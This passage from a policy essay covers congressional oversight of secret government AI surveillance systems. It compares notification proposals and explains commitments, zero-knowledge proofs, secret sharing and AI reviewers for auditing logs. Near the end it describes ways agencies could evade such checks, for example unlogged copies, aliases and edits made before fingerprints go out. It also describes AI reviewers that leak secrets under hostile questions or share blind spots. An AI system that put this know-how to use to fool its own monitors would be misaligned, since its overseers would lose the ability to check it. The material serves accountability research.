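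Their letter cited reports that President Trump had spent hours talking to xAI's Grok in December 2025 and had asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Maduro. If the reports are right, he discussed the idea with a company's chatbot in the weeks before the raid, while the Gang of Eight got no notice of it. Depending on how xAI handled the conversation, its servers may have held a record of one of the government's most sensitive plans.

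Raskin and Garcia also cited, as examples of AI misuse, a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children and a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. They did not say that faulty AI advice had caused the school strike, only that Americans had a right to know if it had. Deeks's law would require the President to report significant failures of high-risk AI to congressional committees. Raskin and Garcia had to rely on press reports, and they could not issue subpoenas because they were in the minority. Their party will gain that power in January 2027.

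Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer made a broader request in September, asking for a classified briefing for all senators, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a report on FingerLakes1.com. He asked how the administration tests powerful AI models before release, keeps advanced chips from China, and plans to defend hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled attacks. Schumer belongs to the Gang of Eight but did not ask to limit the briefing to that group. His questions were mostly about policy, so sharing the answers with 100 senators would carry much less risk from a leak than showing them a surveillance log.

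The administration was keeping some of those policies secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* (2026) described a June executive order that directed a group led by the NSA to design a framework for testing new models, under which AI developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. In August the White House said it would not publish the framework. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were working with companies on secret safety measures, while legislators criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc."

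These arrangements concern the testing of companies' models, not how agencies use AI, but they still give part of the executive early access to very powerful systems. Forethought's 2025 report warned against giving a small group sole access to such systems and recommended sharing access with representatives of other branches.

### Notification duties in the defense and intelligence bills

Congress already requires some notice about military AI. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. The following year's act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither requirement would cover the example system, which recommends surveillance and does not use force.

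The 2026 act devotes a subtitle to AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows. LawAI, a research group, highlights a new Pentagon committee on policy for advanced AI and a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses. Both should improve the Pentagon's own checks, but internal assessments help Congress only if it gets to see them.

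The Senate Armed Services Committee drafted stricter rules for 2027. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon would have to record the data and logic its systems use to select targets, and keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Humans would have to be able to supervise the systems and shut them down, and AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a Democratic bill, so the rules have some cross-party support. But they mainly require record-keeping, and their protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in some other Democratic proposals.

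The intelligence bills for 2027 also address AI. Federal News Network reported that the House version would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and give their inspector general new powers. In *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, Senator Mark Kelly's office announced measures in the Senate version to make the agencies' use of AI more transparent, including in potentially lethal decisions.

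Forethought considers these annual bills a practical way to enact its ideas because Congress has to pass them every year. The December text of the combined bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes the intelligence act as one of its nine divisions.

### The example system under each proposal

Deeks's law might not cover the example system. Surveillance can lead to prosecution only indirectly, and it rarely puts lives at risk. The system would qualify more clearly if its disclosure could damage relations with another country, for instance by revealing that it monitored an ally's phone calls. If it monitored only Americans, the government could argue that the system fell outside the law. O'Keefe's ban would cover it more reliably, because he lists domestic intelligence and criminal investigations.

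| Proposal | Who in Congress learns about the system | When | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks, if the system qualifies | The committees named in the law, perhaps 40 to 80 members | Soon after the President signs, then after significant failures or changes | Authorization |
| O'Keefe | All members for the public text; cleared staff and some members for classified parts | Before anyone uses it | Existence and authorization, plus test results; summary figures later if the law requires them |
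| Forethought | Several members of each major party, or a committee | While it is running | Summary figures, and the raw entries behind an alert |

Suppose again that an official uses the system to watch 12 opposition politicians. Under Deeks's law, the committees would know whom to question, but the Determination would not mention the politicians. The official would probably not report the surveillance as a failure, since the system did what the official wanted. O'Keefe's procedure could prohibit such surveillance in advance and require a regular count of politicians under surveillance. Forethought's alerts would be most likely to reveal the 12 cases, if the log was complete.

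Congress could combine the proposals by approving the system's rules in public, requiring the President to sign for it, and having a few cleared specialists investigate the alerts. About 40 legislators would then know how the system was performing, but only the specialists would need to read raw entries.

### Leaks, delay and expertise

The executive could object that notifying whole committees makes a leak more likely. That would be true if legislators leak far more often than officials, but a leaked Determination would reveal much less than a leaked log, and much of the Determination's content would already be public under O'Keefe's procedure. The research office's staff need not add much risk either. Letting 12 of them read the whole log would increase the number of people with that access by a fifth, from the 60 administrators to 72. If the staff examined only the design and the test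 results, that number would stay at 60.

Delay is a more serious objection to O'Keefe's plan than to Deeks's. Deadlock in Congress would keep every unapproved system, even useful and harmless ones, out of the work O'Keefe's plan lists, whereas under Deeks's law it could not stop a system the President had approved. O'Keefe calls worries about gridlock reasonable but expects disaster if Congress does not oversee the transformation of government more aggressively. He points out that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations.

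He does not propose an emergency procedure, and Congress would probably need one. The procedure could, for example, let the President use an unapproved system for 30 days if the committees got immediate notice and renewal required a vote.

Competition with China adds to the pressure for speed. Rozenshtein doubted that Congress would restrain military AI while both parties saw it as central to that rivalry, and Deeks agreed that Congress might not. She hoped allies would encourage caution, because the United States needs their cooperation. She also thought well-tested systems might appeal more to foreign buyers and the American military. Forethought also takes the downsides of delay seriously and prefers safeguards that do not greatly slow the government's adoption of AI.

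Patel asks whether legislators and their staff could evaluate the information even if they got it. O'Keefe answers in part that judging one system is easier than writing rules for every possible system. A committee can ask for the test results, try the prototype and question the people who built it, much as senators question a nominee. The research office O'Keefe proposes and the joint committee Deeks proposes would supply the experts.

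Those experts would still depend on the executive branch for many of the tests. The Senate's draft defense bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons and military AI work reliably under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

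## Checking secret AI logs without handing them over

The experts in these proposals would still work mostly from figures and records that the agency chose to give them. They could catch a false figure by reading the raw log, but then any of them could leak the log. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. Overseers can use a commitment to detect later changes to a record they have never seen. An agency can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed a rule without revealing the data. Secret sharing lets a group hold an encrypted copy of a log that no single member can open.

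### Fingerprints that expose later changes

A commitment is a short code that a computer calculates from a record. Nobody can work backward from the code to the record, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second record with the same code. Suppose the agency running the example system sends the intelligence committees a code calculated from its log every night. The committees learn nothing about the targets, but an auditor who gets access to the log a year later can recalculate each night's code. If anyone has since changed or deleted an entry, the result will not match the code the committees received.

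Short records need extra protection. If a record held only a legislator's name, anyone with the fingerprint could calculate the fingerprints of all 535 names and see which one matched. The software therefore adds a long random number to the record before calculating its fingerprint, and the agency keeps that number secret until it opens the record.

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do, each log entry contains a fingerprint of earlier entries, so changing an entry invalidates all later ones. Other designs arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so an auditor can check one entry without downloading the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only three kilobytes of proof. The same method already protects the certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites.

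*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever deploys an AI agent responsible for protecting its logs. Here, that would be the agency under review. An administrator who controlled the whole chain could alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore proposes storing fingerprints outside the organization, for example on a blockchain or with a time-stamping service. For a secret system, storing them on a computer in the committees' secure rooms would be enough.

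If the agency deleted the log, the committees could use the fingerprint to prove that it was gone, but not to recover it.

### Proving that a plan follows a rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. Suppose the agency has a plan for dividing next month's cases among three review teams, and no team may get two linked cases. The overseer knows which case numbers are linked but may not see the plan. They repeat three steps many times:

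1. The agency assigns the colors red, green and blue to the three teams at random, and sends the overseer a separate commitment to each case's color.
2. The overseer picks one pair of linked cases at random.
3. The agency opens those two commitments, and the overseer checks that the colors differ.

The agency reassigns the colors in every round, so the overseer never learns which team has which case. If the agency has no valid plan, at least one linked pair must have matching colors in every round. With 100 linked pairs, each round has at least a 1 percent chance of exposing the problem. After 1,000 rounds, the agency's chance of avoiding detection is less than 1 in 20,000.

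This proves that the agency knows a valid plan but not that it followed the plan. To prove what it did, the agency has to tie the proof to records it committed to at the time.

Modern systems replace the overseer's random choices with numbers calculated from the commitments, so the exchange becomes one file that anyone can check later. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which one AI agent proves to another that a client's order is below a limit without revealing the amount. Making the proof took 6.2 milliseconds on one ordinary processor, and checking it took 1.0 millisecond.

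### Splitting a key among eight people

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open, but no fewer. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir proposed splitting a secret number instead.

To let any two holders recover the number, someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Two holders can redraw the line from their points, but one point alone is useless because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. If five holders must cooperate, the line is replaced by a curve that takes five points to redraw. Real systems do the calculations with a limited set of whole numbers, so that four points leave every possible value of the secret number equally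 likely.

To protect a log, the agency encrypts a copy by scrambling it with a secret number called a key, then splits the key into shares. Suppose each member of the Gang of Eight holds one share, so each party has four. The table is based on the assumption that each holder independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking their share within a year.

| Shares needed | Can one party open the log alone? | Can one party block it? | Chance that enough shares leak |
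|---|---|---|---|
| Any four of eight | Yes | No | About 7 in ten million |
| Any five of eight | No | Yes | About 5.5 in a billion |
| Any five of nine, with a ninth holder outside both parties | No | No, if the ninth holder agrees to open it | About 12 in a billion |

If each of the eight held a full copy of the log, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7.7 percent. Requiring five shares to reconstruct the log makes a leak of the stored file over ten million times less likely.

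These figures rely on the holders acting independently. If some outrage gave each holder a 10 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that five shares leaked would rise to about 0.04 percent, still far below the 57 percent chance of a leak with eight full copies. Five angry holders could also agree to open the log together.

The choice between four and five shares determines whether one party can open the log alone. Shamir noted that a threshold can give a large enough majority the power to act and a large enough minority the power to block it. If an official has used the example system to watch 12 opposition politicians, a five-share rule lets the official's party keep the log closed. A four-share rule lets the opposition open it, but also lets either party search the log for material to use against the other. A ninth holder, such as the head of GAO, would avoid both problems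 if both parties trusted that person.

Splitting the key protects the stored file, but people who open it can still leak what they read. If all eight read an entry, the chance that at least one reveals it within a year is back to 7.7 percent. The agency could limit the damage by encrypting each case with a separate key, so that opening 12 cases would leave the other 1,988 locked. Shamir described a check-signing machine that combines executives' shares into a temporary key and destroys that key after use. A similar machine in a secure room could open one case without giving anyone a reusable key.

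Holders can also lose their shares. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, an association of cryptographers had to void its 2025 election because one of three trustees lost his key and counting the votes required all three keys. The association will now require only two, NDTV reported. A log that requires five of eight shares can still be decrypted if three are lost.

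### A design for secret court orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) combined these tools to make one kind of government secret checkable, the court orders that American law enforcement agencies use to get people's data from technology companies. In 2016 these agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal such orders so that suspects do not find out, and companies are often forbidden to tell their users.

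Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget to unseal many surveillance orders and that almost nobody appeals them. He also said that neither Congress nor the public could tell how much surveillance there was. Officials can abuse this secrecy. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

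The design involves judges, law enforcement agencies, companies and the public. They share a ledger that everyone can read and nobody can edit, though the judges, agencies and companies can add to it. Frankle and colleagues assume that courts will follow the procedure but that agencies and companies may cheat. Each order goes through four steps:

1. The judge signs the order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date when the seal expires.
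2. The agency sends the order to the company. It also posts a commitment to its request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the ledger, hands over the data, and posts a proof that it sent only what the order covers.
4. Once the seal expires, anyone can ask for the order and compare it with the judge's commitment.

A forged order would fail at the second step, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment.

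The courts can also publish totals without pooling their files. Each judge splits the number of orders she issued into 12 random-looking shares that add up to it, and sends one to each of 12 federal appeals courts. The appeals courts combine the shares to calculate the national total. Nobody can work out an individual judge's number unless all 12 courts are compromised. With a slower calculation, the appeals courts can find how many courts issued more than ten orders for Google data.

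The public therefore learns that an order exists, when its seal expires, whether the agency and company kept to it, and the totals, but not who the target is. Even so, a single new commitment in a district with few orders might warn a criminal gang, so the design lets a judge sign as an unnamed member of a group of courts. An agency can also prove that its request matches one of many recent orders without showing which.

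| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Storing one proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments it refers to |
| Making a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a match with one known order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds once the shares arrive |

The added time would be trivial for a process that already takes hours or days. The team ran the tests on a single computer with made-up data, so the tests showed that the mathematics is fast enough but not that hundreds of courthouses could run the system smoothly. Smith called the system a proof of concept and hoped that court administrators would adopt it once it became reality, according to MIT CSAIL (2018).

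Setting up the proofs also requires random numbers that would let anyone who kept them forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court or other trusted court bodies run this setup together with institutions from other branches. The proofs are then sound as long as at least one participant behaves honestly and destroys its share of the random numbers.

The biggest weakness is that an agency and a company could collude and post nothing to the ledger. Frankle and colleagues rely on judges in criminal trials to catch this, because a judge can demand the ledger entries before admitting the evidence. They suggest extending the design to the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance, but much of the data collected under its oversight may never reach a trial.

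### Checking a count of politicians

With these tools, overseers could check, for instance, how many legislators and candidates the example system had recommended for surveillance. The committees and the agency would agree on a list of names. Each quarter, the agency would report a number and prove that it was correct for the log behind the nightly fingerprints the committees already held. A false answer of zero would fail the check. If the agency reported 12, the committees would know about the problem without learning whom the system had recommended, and could ask the key holders to open those 12 entries.

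Such proofs should take little computing time. If each of the 2,000 yearly recommendations needed a proof as slow as the slowest that Frankle and colleagues measured, one computer like theirs could finish them all in about three days.

The wording of the claim matters as much as the proof. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires people to fix a claim before anyone reads the records, so that an agency can't choose a definition to suit the result. It describes a firm that says a person approves every external email. The mail system shows that a message went out, but the separate authorization log contains no approval for it. If a log lacks a required field, an auditor may be unable to tell whether anyone broke the rule. The example system would therefore have to record each target's identity in a standard form.

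### What never reaches the log

The official could still enter a politician under an alias or a phone number. The count would then be zero, and the proof would still be valid. Gopalakrishna considers this the main limit on such proofs, since they apply to the value someone committed to, even if it doesn't match the true record. Gopalakrishna's partial remedy is to have sealed hardware certify which program read the value from its source. That would prevent tampering between the source and the proof, but it could not correct a false entry in the source. Gopalakrishna tested this remedy only against a mock certifying authority.

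Proofs also don't constrain anyone who can act without producing one. An analyst could run the same search on a second copy of the system with logging turned off. Overseers might catch this by comparing the log with records that someone else keeps, such as a phone company's list of the wiretaps it has set up. In the court design, the judge, the agency and the company can each notice when another's records don't match their own. If one agency approved the surveillance, carried it out and kept the log, the example system might have no one outside the agency with records to compare.

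Administrators also remain a risk, because they can read the agency's own copy no matter how many people share the key to the overseers' copy, and they can alter the day's entries before that night's fingerprint goes out. Sending a fingerprint every minute would leave them much less time to alter entries. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a proposal for auditing AI systems with zero-knowledge proofs, says that the method moves trust instead of removing it. The proposal assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer producing the proofs, which is one of the things overseers of a secret system would most want to check.

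Some rules are also too vague for compliance to be proved. A computer can check whether a judge signed an order, but it has no exact formula for checking "no surveillance for political reasons." *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, similarly argues that a perfect record of what an agent did cannot establish that the purpose was legitimate.

### AI reviewers that report only violations

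An AI model could apply a vague rule by reading the log entries and judging each one. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores private data safely, while the business wants to protect its secrets. The two agree on a question and a model that can answer only YES or NO. The model reads the business's code and database, gives its answer, and keeps no memory of what it read. An agency and a committee could agree on a question about political surveillance in the same way.

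Overseers would have to set the questions in advance, because someone free to ask any yes-or-no question could identify one target among a million people in 20 questions by halving the list each time.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, because it depends on the model's competence. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to the same kind of coloring puzzle as the review-team example, it was right only 35 percent of the time. Current models are far more capable, but the test still shows why ordinary software should check exact rules. Even that older model wrote correct code for checking solutions more often than it checked them correctly itself.

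Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version of the idea. They ran small AI models inside a sealed part of a computer that its administrators cannot read, and the hardware certified which model had produced each answer. Sealing the computer does not stop a model from revealing secrets in its answers. The unprotected models did so in roughly half to all of their answers to hostile questions, depending on the model and task. Training the models to resist such questions and adding a second model to check and rewrite the answers cut the rate to 4 percent or less. Allowing only YES or NO answers would reduce it further.

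In one of their tests, an answer that needed no rewriting took about 11 seconds, mostly because of the second model's check. At that pace, one machine could review the example system's 2,000 recommendations in about six hours but would need about a year for three million log entries. Users also have to trust the chip makers. The tests did not cover attacks that infer secrets from signs such as a chip's power use.

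Experience with real systems is limited. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tested sealed evaluations with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in regular use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An article in Lawfare argues that both sides can inspect every byte of the code that does the checking, which nobody can do with a human inspector. This is a real advantage for ordinary software, but it helps less with an AI reviewer, because inspecting the code that runs a model does not reveal how the model will judge a difficult case.

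*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a system that checks an AI agent's proposed actions without showing the auditor anything readable. It compares each action with known unsafe examples while both are encrypted. A typical check took 0.176 seconds. On 1,252 test actions, SealCall scored 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. If it caught 84 percent of violations, it would find about ten of the 12 politicians.

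However, SealCall needs a trusted controller to encrypt the actions, hold the key and act on the results. This design protects an honest user from a prying auditor. In a secret government system, the controller would probably belong to the agency, which could submit false actions or ignore the warnings.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that AI reviewers built on the same model share blind spots, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of violations. If their mistakes were independent, three reviewers would together miss only 0.1 percent. But if half of each one's misses came from a flaw in the shared model, at least 5 percent of violations would be missed however many copies were added. A reviewer built on a different model would help more. The paper also requires a named human to sign the final opinion.

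An AI reviewer also needs access to the secrets it checks. Its memory can be wiped afterward, unlike a human auditor's, but until then it is one more insider that can read the whole log. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test such models under hostile conditions and monitor them continuously. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cautions that it is unclear when AI auditors will be reliable enough.

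The reviewer could also raise the automated alerts that Forethought proposes by sending the eight key holders only the case numbers of the flagged recommendations (about 31 of the 2,000 in the earlier example). Any five holders could then open the entries. If the four holders from one party refused, the flagged cases would stay closed unless the law had added a ninth holder or required the eight to open every flagged case.
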